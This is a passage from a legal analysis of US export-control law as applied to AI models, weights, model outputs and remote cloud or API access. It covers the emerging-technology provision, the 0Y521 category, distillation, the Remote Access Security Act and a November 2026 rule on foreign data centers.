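The June 2026 letter named two models. Mayer Brown observes that, if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also notes that the letter does not identify any item for which the models are necessary, which leaves the third premise unsupported. If "model" means a copy of the code and weights, the government can answer that the copy is itself software, so it need not identify another item. If "model" means the system that customers query, it includes chips, filters and staff as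 well as software. Customers use that system but do not receive it. Whether such use counts as a release is a separate question, but a service does not become a commodity, software or technology just because an item is needed to provide it.

Rozenshtein suggests that some model outputs could themselves be technology. A Just Security article on AI outputs argues that this is clear under existing law, since the definition of technology does not depend on whether a human or a machine produced the information. That seems right, because if an engineer's written instructions for building a controlled device are technology, the same instructions from a chatbot are too.

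Suppose the firm in Singapore asks the California company's model how to build intrusion software that evades a particular defense, and the model produces a new and detailed method. That output could well be controlled technology under the intrusion-software entry, but most outputs would not be. A general lesson in programming is not "peculiarly responsible" for anything on the list, and a summary of public websites generally falls under the exclusion for published information. The entry also exempts "vulnerability disclosure", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines to include reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. The same technical details could therefore be controlled or exempt depending on the purpose for which they are provided.

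This theory has good support in the text, but it would justify only a requirement to block certain answers or to get a license before giving them. It does not make the whole model an item, any more than one controlled blueprint makes an entire engineering firm an item. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the June letter did not mention individual outputs, and that answers the model has not yet written are at most potential technology.

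The weights are the best fit for a control on an AI model as a whole. They are a definite thing that the company can copy and send, and someone who receives them with suitable code has the model itself. They are therefore easier to defend as an item than a service is, and controlling them covers more than controlling a few of the model's dangerous answers.

BIS could strengthen its case by listing the complete model as software and the weights as technology required to operate it. Mayer Brown suggests a quicker option: publishing technical criteria for dangerous models in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has yet to classify permanently. That category has separate codes for software and technology, so officials would have to choose one or use both. Either approach could cover the copy of the weights in Ireland, but would not by itself cover the firm in Singapore, which uses the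 model every day without receiving the weights.

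## The emerging-technology provision

Besides the Act's general powers, Congress gave the government a procedure for technologies too new to be on any control list. The emerging-technology provision, section 4817, requires officials to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and then control their export. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* shows no amendments as of April 2026. AI was an obvious candidate from the start, and Commerce cited the provision in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but no published rule has identified AI models or their weights under it.

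The provision came out of a dispute over foreign investment. The interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. Akin Gump recounts that an early version of a 2018 investment bill would have let CFIUS also review American companies' overseas joint ventures, in case they gave sensitive know-how to foreign partners. Over many hearings, a consensus formed that this would burden harmless ventures and still miss know-how that companies sold outright. Congress instead told the export control agencies to look harder for sensitive technologies and to control them regardless of the type of deal.

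### Identifying a technology

Officials who wanted to use the provision for AI models that can find previously unknown security flaws in software would have to work through "a regular, ongoing interagency process," which the U.S. Code requires the President to lead with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and any other appropriate agencies. Some earlier proposals would have let a single department, such as Defense, pick technologies for control.

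The agencies look for technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and are not already "critical technologies" under the first five categories of the foreign-investment law. Those categories include weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous germs and toxins, and many sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, so the provision is meant to cover technologies they leave out.

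Congress did not define "essential". Akin Gump reads it as a higher bar than an ordinary security concern, and as ruling out controls meant only to protect an industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has read the word more broadly than its literal meaning, which might cover only technologies that the United States needs for its own defense. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed potential uses in weapons, spying or terrorism as reasons a technology might qualify, along with any military or intelligence advantage for the United States. BIS later applied the provision to four marine toxins, although the United States has little need for them in its defense. On BIS's reading, a model would qualify fairly easily if it could find security flaws, but not just because it was popular.

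The agencies must draw on public information, classified intelligence, what CFIUS has learned from its reviews, and advice from BIS's committees of outside experts. One of those committees has the job of identifying technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years.

They must also take three factors into account:

- how far other countries have developed the technology,
- how controls might affect its development in the United States,
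- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

The provision requires only that the factors be considered, so a control can do poorly on one of them and still be allowed. Cremean applied all three to AI and concluded that hardware controls have marginal benefits at best and software controls have limited effectiveness. The conclusion about software is more convincing for published code than for closed weights, which a foreign laboratory can't simply download. But a control on models that foreign developers already match would do poorly on the first and third factors. The AI Diffusion Rule's moving threshold was meant to address a similar problem.

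Finally, the process must "include a notice and comment period". The Export Control Reform Act itself imposes this requirement, so BIS's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove it.

### The controls that follow

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on its export, reexport or in-country transfer. BIS can choose how strict to make the controls after considering existing country restrictions and the technology's likely uses and users. It must at least require a license for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China.

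That minimum is a reason to define a technology narrowly. If the agencies had identified all of natural language processing, BIS would have had to require a license for an American company to share even routine unpublished translation techniques with a Chinese partner, unless an exception applied.

BIS can impose the controls by regulation or through "interim controls". The section's example of an interim control is telling a particular person that an export needs a license, which describes an is-informed letter. When companies apply for licenses, BIS must consider any threat information from the Director of National Intelligence. BIS may also require a joint venture to name the significant owners of its foreign partners.

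Two exceptions are mandatory. As with the general powers, BIS may not control anything that IEEPA's exemptions protect or that another law forbids it to regulate.

Five more exceptions are optional, and they apply even to the minimum requirement for embargoed countries. BIS need not require a license when an American company:

- sells or licenses a finished item, with associated technology, that it generally offers its customers,
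- sells a product along with integration services that it generally offers,
- transfers equipment and the technology to operate it, if the recipient could not use the equipment to produce critical technologies,
- buys goods or services from a foreign supplier that gets no further right to use the company's technology,
- contributes to an industry standard.

If the California company licensed copies of the same packaged model to all its customers, the model might well count as a finished item. BIS could then choose not to require licenses for those sales, even to China. But the company could not claim the exception on its own, because Congress said only that BIS is not *required* to control such sales.

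The State Department must then propose that the relevant international groups adopt the control too. For most dual-use technology, the group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. If the group has not added the technology to its list after three years, the agency responsible for the American control may decide whether national security justifies keeping it, but the control does not lapse automatically. A proposal to control advanced AI models could easily stall because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member.

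### How BIS has used the provision

BIS began in November 2018 by requesting comments on fourteen broad categories of technology. It listed eleven examples under AI and machine learning, including neural networks, natural language processing, "AI cloud technologies" and AI chipsets. It gave the public thirty days to suggest how to define emerging technologies and which ones mattered for security.

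In that notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for candidate technologies and did not identify any itself. It also wrote that it did not want to extend its jurisdiction to technologies outside the EAR. The entry for AI cloud technologies is therefore weak evidence that BIS thought it could control remote use of a model.

The first control that appeared to result from the emerging-technology provision was narrow. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a license to send certain image-analysis software anywhere except Canada. To be covered, software had to let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in satellite images or similar data, adjust the samples for scale, color and rotation, train a neural network on them, and use the network to find more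 such objects. The bureau cited the Act in general but not the emerging-technology provision, so the control was not an identification under that provision.

BIS had more trouble with the words "emerging" and "foundational", which Congress also left undefined. A technology might be a small improvement on one company's existing product but still be in development at its competitors. The marine toxins were also hard to classify, because they occur in nature but chemists had recently found easier ways to make and purify them. In *Commerce Control List* (2022), its proposal to control the toxins, BIS announced that it would stop sorting technologies into the two groups because doing so had sometimes delayed controls. It now calls them all "Section 1758 technologies", after the provision's number in the original legislation. The change seems sensible, since Congress attached the same consequences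 to both words.

That August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) applied the new label to four technologies that Wassenaar members had already agreed to control. One was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure that helps manufacturers make smaller and faster chips. The others were two semiconductor materials and a combustion technology for gas turbine engines. BIS applied three of the controls immediately. It delayed the control on chip-design software by sixty days and asked for comments on how to implement it, because companies may find it hard to tell whether a design program is specially made for these transistors.

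The control on toxins took longer. BIS proposed it in May 2022 as a purely American control, and *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) completed it in January 2023. By then it had become part of an international control under the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials.

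In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on quantum computing items, chipmaking equipment and machines for 3D-printing metal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls Including for Quantum Chips* (2024) quotes a senior official describing them as "new emerging technology controls". The background section of the rule, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), cites the provision only for the duty to seek multilateral adoption. But that duty applies only to identified technologies, so BIS presumably thought it had identified these. The controls took effect on publication, and the public then had two months to comment.

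Officials also weighed the quantum controls' effect on American research. More than half of the quantum-related degrees that US universities award go to temporary residents. BIS concluded that requiring licenses for staff from countries such as China would be "devastating" to progress in the field, so it let companies share the technology with these employees if the companies filed annual reports. The same concern would arise with AI models, since AI companies commonly employ foreign engineers like the Indian engineer at the California company.

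BIS has used the provision to control materials, software and know-how, even though the Act defines "technology" mainly as information. This practice helps the government with AI models, because it would not have to settle whether weights are technology or software before identifying them under the provision. A challenger could answer that the provision's exceptions distinguish a "finished item" from its "associated technology", which suggests that Congress meant something closer to know-how. That argument would also undermine the existing controls on toxins and chip-design software.

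### Whether interim controls require identification first

The hardest question about the provision is whether BIS can impose an interim control before the agencies have finished identifying a technology. Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay both summarize the provision as authority for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but both omit the condition that the technology be identified through the interagency process.

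The full text in the U.S. Code directs the Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a), including through interim controls". Grammatically, an interim control is one way to control a technology the agencies have already identified. The other way is "publishing additional regulations", so an interim control would apply while BIS drafts a control list entry. BIS read the text this way three months after Congress passed the Act, writing that Commerce could impose controls, "including interim controls", once a technology "has been identified".

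The word "interim" somewhat supports the government's position. A control that had to wait for months of public comment would be of little use in an emergency. It would also be odd to send a private letter after a public proceeding, since every company in the field would already know what was coming. Congress called the process "ongoing" without saying that the comment period must end before controls begin. Akin Gump read the provision in 2018 as requiring notice and comment before any new control, but BIS's rules of August 2022 and September 2024 both imposed controls before BIS had received comments on them.

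These arguments support moving the comment period, but the word "identified" remains in the statute. If the danger were urgent, the departments could meet, examine the evidence and record a finding within days. BIS could then send a letter at once and invite comments afterward. This reading seems best because it makes interim controls useful in an emergency without making the identification process optional. An interim control that BIS never followed with a public notice would be much harder to defend.

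The provision could also be read more strictly, so that a technology is not identified "pursuant to subsection (a)" until the public has commented. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal on marine toxins supports this reading. In it, the bureau described the toxins only as "identified for evaluation" and explained that it was seeking comments because the identification process must include them. The government could reply that it asked for comments on AI in 2018, but that request was about neural networks in general and came years before the models in question existed, so nobody had a fair chance to comment on controlling them.

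The June letter would be hard to defend even under the more flexible reading. Within a week, four House members asked Commerce whether it had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The following month, Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that departments give on license applications. That is a good answer for a letter based on the Secretary's general powers or an end-use rule, but a poor one for a letter based on this provision, because here the purpose of the interagency process is to choose the technology.

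No court has settled the point. Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit after Anthropic's foreign customers regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion LegalTech.

### Using the general powers instead

BIS may still be able to impose the same control under its general powers if it has not followed the identification process. Akin Gump concludes that the government would have the same authority if Congress had left the provision out. On this view, Congress ordered officials to search for new technologies and set standards for the search, but did not reduce their existing discretion.

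The obvious objection to Akin Gump's view is that the procedure means little if BIS can avoid it by citing another section. The better support for the view is the rule excluding technologies already in the first five categories, which shows that Congress expected BIS to keep adding items to the control list in the ordinary way. The provision's final clause, which preserves the President's authority under "any other provision of law relating to the control of exports", is weaker support. It begins "Nothing in this chapter", and the chapter is the whole Act, so the other laws are most naturally statutes outside it.

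A mistake under the emerging-technology provision need not invalidate a control if BIS also cited a valid general power and met that power's conditions.

### The 0Y521 holding category

BIS can already list a new item quickly under those general powers. In 2012 it created the 0Y521 series for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. The Y stands for the product group, so new software goes in 0D521 and new technology in 0E521. BIS said at the time that such items would typically be emerging technologies, and Akin Gump describes the 2018 provision as essentially turning this procedure into law.

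To use the category, Commerce needs Defense and State to agree that an item may provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or that foreign policy justifies a control. Unlike under the emerging-technology provision, Commerce does not have to show that the item is essential to national security, and it can take comments after the control begins.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the geospatial software in this category. Exporters needed a license for every country but Canada, BIS reviewed applications case by case, and the only license exception was for the US government. An entry lasts one year unless BIS extends it, which it can do only if the government has proposed the control to an international group. If BIS does nothing, the item becomes EAR99. BIS extended the geospatial entry to January 2022 (Thompson Hine, *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial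 Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2021).

An entry can describe an item by its model number or in broader terms that are not specific to one company. If BIS followed Mayer Brown's suggestion and listed AI models under this provision, it could name one company's model or cover every model that passes a certain test of how well it finds security flaws. The broader description would treat competitors alike and let them know in advance whether their models were covered, which a private letter does not. The main drawback is that the license requirement would extend to close allies such as Britain and Japan, at least until BIS wrote a permanent entry.

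### The effect on foreign investment

A technology that BIS controls under the emerging-technology provision automatically becomes a "critical technology" in CFIUS reviews. This affects companies that develop the technology, even if they never export it. Orrick's *Initiative to Designate Emerging and Foundational Technologies* (2018) warned that parties to foreign investments in such companies might have to notify CFIUS. Cleary Trade Watch's *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies* (2022) also linked the controls to CFIUS reviews when BIS controlled the four technologies in August 2022.

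Suppose a Brazilian fund wants to buy 5 percent of the California company and take a seat on its board. CFIUS can review small investments in critical-technology companies if they come with a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions about the technology. The parties generally must notify CFIUS before closing if the company would need a license to export its critical technology to the investor. The fund's investment would therefore need a filing if BIS required a license to send the company's models to Brazil, but probably not if BIS required one only for embargoed countries.

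An interim control could have the same effect. The investment law covers technologies "controlled" under the provision and does not expressly require a published rule. If BIS sent the California company a valid letter under the provision, the company's models would seem to become critical technologies that day. The letter could determine whether foreign investors had to file, but they might not know about it.

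Using 0Y521 would not avoid this. BIS controls 0Y521 items for regional stability, and the investment law's second category of critical technologies already includes items on the control list for that reason. On a literal reading, BIS could also no longer identify a model in 0Y521 under the emerging-technology provision, because the model would already be a critical technology. BIS would probably have to choose one route at a time.

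### What identifying AI models would require

In principle the provision can cover AI models, even though they are intangible, since BIS has already used it to control software. If weights are an item, such a control could apply to the copy that the California company keeps in Ireland.

The agencies would first have to define the technology. In its rules under the provision, BIS has described materials, toxins, equipment or software by their characteristics and has not named one company's products. Other developers could not tell from the product name "Claude Fable 5" whether their models are the same technology. A definition based on training compute would be easy to apply but would include some harmless models. One based on performance in security tests would track the danger more closely, but a developer might not know the result until training was finished.

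The departments would then need to record why such models are essential to national security, what foreign developers can already do, and how a license requirement would affect American laboratories with many foreign staff. They would have to invite public comment, and BIS would have to require licenses at least for embargoed countries, subject to any exceptions. The State Department would have to take the proposal to Wassenaar or another suitable group.

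Identifying a technology under this provision would not change what counts as an export. The provision lets BIS control the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of a technology after the agencies have identified it, and those terms mean the same as in the rest of the Act.

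## Whether remote use is an export

Even if a model is an item, Commerce's power over items applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers it in-country. The Singapore firm from the earlier example does two things over the internet that might count. It runs its own programs on chips rented from the California company, and it sends prompts to the company's model and gets answers back. The legal answer could differ between the two.

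### The definition in the regulations

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), "export" means one of three things:

- shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner,
- giving a foreign person in the United States technology or source code, by release or some other transfer (a deemed export, which does not cover object code),
- transferring the registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to foreign parties.

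A satellite stays in orbit when its owner sells it, so BIS needed a special provision to make the change of control an export. BIS has written no such provision for chips or models.

BIS also used "means" here, so its list is closed even though the Act's definition of "export" is open-ended. BIS would probably have to amend this section before treating remote use as an export.

### Renting chips

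When the Singapore firm rents chips in Oregon, it sends in programs and data and gets results back. The chips stay in Oregon, so no commodity leaves the country. The deemed export rule doesn't cover the rental either, because it applies to technology and source code, not hardware, and only to releases to foreign persons in the United States.

BIS reached the same result in a January 2009 advisory opinion, after a company asked about cloud computing and "grid" computing, an older way of pooling scattered machines. BIS (2009) said that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It would be exporting only if it also sent customers controlled software, or manuals or technical help that were not publicly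 available.

BIS's reasoning depended on the fact that nothing was shipped. The opinion answered one company's questions, and by that company's account the provider could not see what its customers were running. A provider that sets aside ten thousand chips for a single AI developer knows much more, but BIS's reasoning did not depend on the provider's ignorance.

BIS did recognize two limits. One is the rule on the activities of US persons, which requires a provider to get a license, even if it exports nothing, when it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will do so.

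The other limit concerns a license exception that, at the time, let companies ship certain computers abroad on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS concluded that this condition still applied if the buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service, except in systems that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. BIS therefore accepted in 2009 that it could restrict remote use by placing conditions on a computer's export. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers restricts cloud use in the same way.

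If the Singapore firm trains a model in Oregon and downloads the weights, the weights do leave the United States, and the download is an export if weights are an item. In 2009 BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of a customer's data, because the customer got the main benefit from sending it. But a customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States.

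BIS's 2016 rule partly closed this gap. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, anyone who causes a release of technology or software, even to themselves, needs the same authorization that an export would. The Singapore firm would therefore be responsible for any license its download required, although BIS would have trouble enforcing that against a company with no American presence. Because BIS has removed its control list entry for weights, most such downloads would not need a license.

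### Sending prompts to a model

The closest precedent for a model API is an opinion from November 2014 about online software stores whose customers used programs on the seller's server without downloading them. Some of the programs contained restricted encryption, and some customers were foreign governments that would have needed a license to receive a copy.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software when a foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes the data and returns it. The foreign governments in question could therefore use the encryption programs without a license. BIS applied the same reasoning to a store on a foreign server and found no reexport.

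A language model on a server fits this description well, since it takes in a prompt, processes it and returns an answer. By BIS's reasoning, the California company does not export its model by answering the Singapore firm's prompts, whether the model runs in Oregon or in Ireland. The same would hold if BIS put the model on the control list as software, since BIS applied this reasoning to encryption programs it already controlled.

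If an answer is itself controlled technology, sending it to Singapore would be an export, and the company cannot avoid this by describing its product as a service. In the preamble to its 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the EAR generally do not control services as such, but do cover exports of technology made in connection with a service. BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context".

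The government could respond that weights are technology, so an opinion about software doesn't decide the question. The government would still have to show that the customer receives that technology, which is difficult for a customer abroad because the weights never leave the server.

When a foreign customer is inside the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle, whether remote use is an export depends on the meaning of "release". Before 2016, the regulations treated foreign nationals' visual inspection of American equipment and facilities as a release, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this because people can look at a machine without learning how to make it. Inspection now counts only if it reveals technology or source code, and a conversation or written exchange counts only if it conveys them. "Theoretical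 or potential access" is not a release.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 letter applies this test to Anthropic's models. A user sees an answer but not the weights, architecture or source code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model's technology. That conclusion seems right under the current regulations.

The essay supports this by comparing API access with sharing object code. An American company can give a foreign engineer in its own office a complete copy of a program in object code without making a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer could reconstruct some of the source code from it. An API customer gets much less, because the program stays with the company.

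The comparison is strongest for foreign customers in the United States, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports. Emailing the same program to Singapore would be an ordinary export. For customers abroad, the comparison shows only that BIS distinguishes between giving someone an item and giving them a chance to reconstruct it.

Commerce could also rely on the definition of a deemed export, which covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology. One commenter found "otherwise transferring" confusing, but BIS kept it in 2016, explaining that releases are a subset of transfers. This implies that some transfers are not releases, and Commerce could argue that access to a model is one of them. But a transfer normally leaves the recipient with something, and the regulation's next paragraph, which determines the country a deemed export goes to, mentions only releases.

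Commerce could also argue that a customer's API key is "access information". Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that this term includes passwords and decryption keys, and that giving one to a foreign person can complete an export of the technology it unlocks. However, an API key lets the customer use the service but not open the file of weights.

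### Distillation

The government's strongest reply is that customers can use a model's answers to build a near copy of it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way. The argument is that if a customer can reproduce a model from enough of its answers, selling access to those answers is a way of transferring the model.

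The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the possibility of distillation is just another kind of potential access. Like distillation, recovering source code from object code is slow and difficult, and the possibility of doing so does not make sharing object code a deemed export.

This argument works well against a ban on all foreign customers, since most of them are not distilling anything. It is weaker against a customer who has already collected ten million answers and started training on them, because the distillation is then actual rather than theoretical.

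But even a successful distiller does not obtain the original weights. The new model has its own weights and may differ in size and architecture. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to roughly 4 gigabytes of text, whereas the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about a terabyte. The customer may end up with many of the same capabilities, but the EAR control items, not capabilities.

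A better version of the argument would treat the collected answers themselves as technology, because they are information used to develop the new model. Commerce would then have to show that the answers were *necessary* for developing it, which is hard if the developer could have used other data. Commerce would also need an entry covering the new model or the technology for making it if the control were based on the Commerce Control List. This theory could justify restricting bulk collection by certain developers, but not ordinary use abroad, such as an accountant in Canada asking the model about spreadsheets.

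In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS addressed distillation only in its method for counting training compute and did not regulate API access. It seems to have regarded distillation as a way to make a new model, not as an export of the original.

The 2016 rule also makes it harder to hold the provider responsible. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that if someone hacks into a database and takes controlled technology, the hacker, not the unwitting victim, has caused the release. By the same reasoning, a customer who secretly distills a model in breach of contract would be responsible for any release. The provider would have a weaker defense if it knew about the plan and helped.

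### Employees who handle the weights

Unlike a customer, the California company's Indian engineer may copy the weights to a new server, fine-tune them or load them onto a laptop. Giving the engineer the weights is probably a deemed export, unless weights are treated like object code.

Even here, "reveal" fits awkwardly, since an engineer learns very little from looking at a file of 500 billion numbers. The government would do better to rely on "otherwise transferring", which describes fairly well the act of giving someone a working copy.

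How the engineer uses the weights matters more than their job title. Under the 2016 rule, an employee who has permission to open the weights but never does has only potential access. An employee who only asks the model questions through an internal chat tool is in much the same position as a customer.

A company that stores its weights with a cloud provider must also consider whether the provider's foreign staff could see them. In its January 2011 opinion, BIS considered foreign network administrators who might see controlled technology that customers had put on a provider's system. BIS concluded that the provider was not making a deemed export, because the provider was not the exporter.

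Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the usual sense. The criticism is fair, because the deemed export rule exists to cover releases in which nothing leaves the country. The post also noted that BIS had not addressed the liability of the customer who put the technology in the cloud.

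The 2016 rule gives that customer a partial defense. BIS explained that placing technology in a database does not cause a third person to take it later. The California company could rely on this if a provider's administrator copied its weights without permission. The defense would be much weaker if the company had hired the provider to manage the weights and knew that foreign staff would work with them.

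### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered changing the law so that Commerce could control remote use without calling it an export. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank policy brief, cites reports that China could rent computing power equal to 670,000 H100s. That would increase its total supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent.

The bill, H.R. 2683, would make remote access a fourth kind of act that Commerce can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines it as access that meets all of these conditions:

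- A foreign person gains access to an item subject to US jurisdiction under the Act.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is physically located.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

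The Singapore firm's chip rental would meet the first three conditions whether the chips were in Oregon or Malaysia. Its use of the model probably would too. If the model is an item, the firm gains access to it, and if it isn't, Commerce could argue that every prompt uses the chips that run the model. The company could answer that a customer who cannot choose or control a chip does not have access to it in any ordinary sense.

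The definition also covers foreign persons inside the United States. The Indian engineer would fall under it just by logging in to the Oregon chips from California, if the Secretary had made the necessary finding. That finding is the main limit on the power, and its "could" standard is not hard to meet.

The bill would restrict no one until BIS wrote rules on which items and users needed a license. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. The bill would add remote access to the Act's policy statement, general powers, licensing standards and penalties. It would leave the emerging-technology provision unchanged, so Commerce would have to use its general powers to control remote access to a newly identified technology.

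An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins. Representative Mike Lawler of New York reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The text the House voted on does not limit coverage to foreign persons "of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, although one cosponsor described it that way in the debate.

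The Senate bill, S. 3519, does contain one. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced it in December 2025 with one cosponsor from each party. As IAPS explains, it is narrower than the House bill in three respects:

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item subject to US jurisdiction under the Act | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people linked to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
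| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |

With infrastructure as a service, customers rent basic computing resources and run their own software on them. Platform as a service adds tools that the provider manages, such as a system for training models. Software as a service gives customers a finished program, and a model API is usually closest to this type of service.

The Senate bill would therefore cover renting chips listed in 3A090 but not sending prompts to a model, because most models are not now on the control list and the bill's definition of infrastructure does not include APIs. Whether the bill would cover the Singapore firm's rental depends on whether a subsidiary counts as headquartered in China when its parent is. IAPS recommends adding platform services, because otherwise a Chinese developer could train the same model on the same chips through a managed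 service, which the law would not cover.

Lawler has also tried to attach the House text to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. He offered one amendment in September 2025 and another in June 2026 (Lawler, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). On the day he offered the second, the advocacy group FDD Action published a coalition letter urging Congress to include it (FDD Action, 2026). In early December 2026 the defense bill was still before Congress, and the Remote Access Security Act had not become law.

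### What the bill implies about current law

A company challenging a control on remote use could argue that Congress would not need this bill if Commerce already had the power to impose one. The sponsors' statements support that argument. Lawler told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" under current law. McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign developers train models on American chips remotely.

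The bill's structure also suggests that its drafters thought remote access was different from an export. They created a separate term for it and inserted that term next to "export" throughout the Act. If they had only wanted to confirm that remote access was an export, they could have added a line to the definition of "export".

The government can reply that legislators often pass bills to settle a doubt, and that some supporters described this bill that way. Representative John Moolenaar said that it "makes it clear" that cloud computing is subject to export control law. Representative Gabe Amo told the House that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves open whether the law covers it implicitly. IAPS writes that the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority.

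The government can also make the more basic objection that an unpassed bill is poor evidence of what an earlier law means. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court said that Congress's failure to act on a proposal supports "several equally tenable inferences", including that existing law already contained the proposed change. The members who voted in January 2026 were also mostly not giving their view of what Congress meant in 2018.

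The inference therefore deserves only modest weight, and more for chips than for models. The House debate was mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips, and nobody discussed whether a chatbot's reply is an export. BIS's record is better evidence. The agency told companies in 2009 and 2014 that remote use was not an export, and confirmed in 2016, after public comment, that potential access was not a release. Congress gave no sign of disagreeing when it passed the Act two years later. Commerce can change its interpretation, but the June 2026 letter that treated access to two Anthropic models as controlled did not amend the definition of export or withdraw the earlier opinions.

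If Congress enacts the House version of the bill, Commerce would have a strong basis for controlling API access to models. The Senate version could weaken Commerce's position, because a court might conclude that Congress had considered remote use and chosen to cover rented infrastructure but not finished software.

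## Controls on foreign data centers that rent out computing power

BIS restricted rented computing power in November 2026, while the Remote Access Security Act was still before Congress. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The main provision requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Following an executive order, BIS uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", but this does not change which chips the rule covers.

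### Who needs a license

The new end-use control, in 15 C.F.R. 744.24, applies to anyone who exports the chips, reexports them or transfers them within a country, such as a chipmaker, a server manufacturer or the data center's owner. They need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

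The license requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the foreign data center can be in any country. A data center in Norway needs the same license as one in Vietnam if it serves the same Chinese company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the new restrictions as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

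The control covers chips in entry 3A090 other than high-bandwidth memory, computers that contain the most powerful of those chips, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the EAR's usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply, so a manufacturer can't avoid the control by building an American chip into a foreign server.

"Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. A seller therefore gains no protection by not asking who the tenants are. BIS expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether those customers have any direct or indirect owners in a D:5 country or Macau. A small Chinese shareholding would not by itself make a license necessary, because the requirement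 depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A startup that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and had no Chinese parent might escape the control.

### What counts as a significant volume

The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million across the chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer in a middle-tier country order more than twice that many each year without a license.

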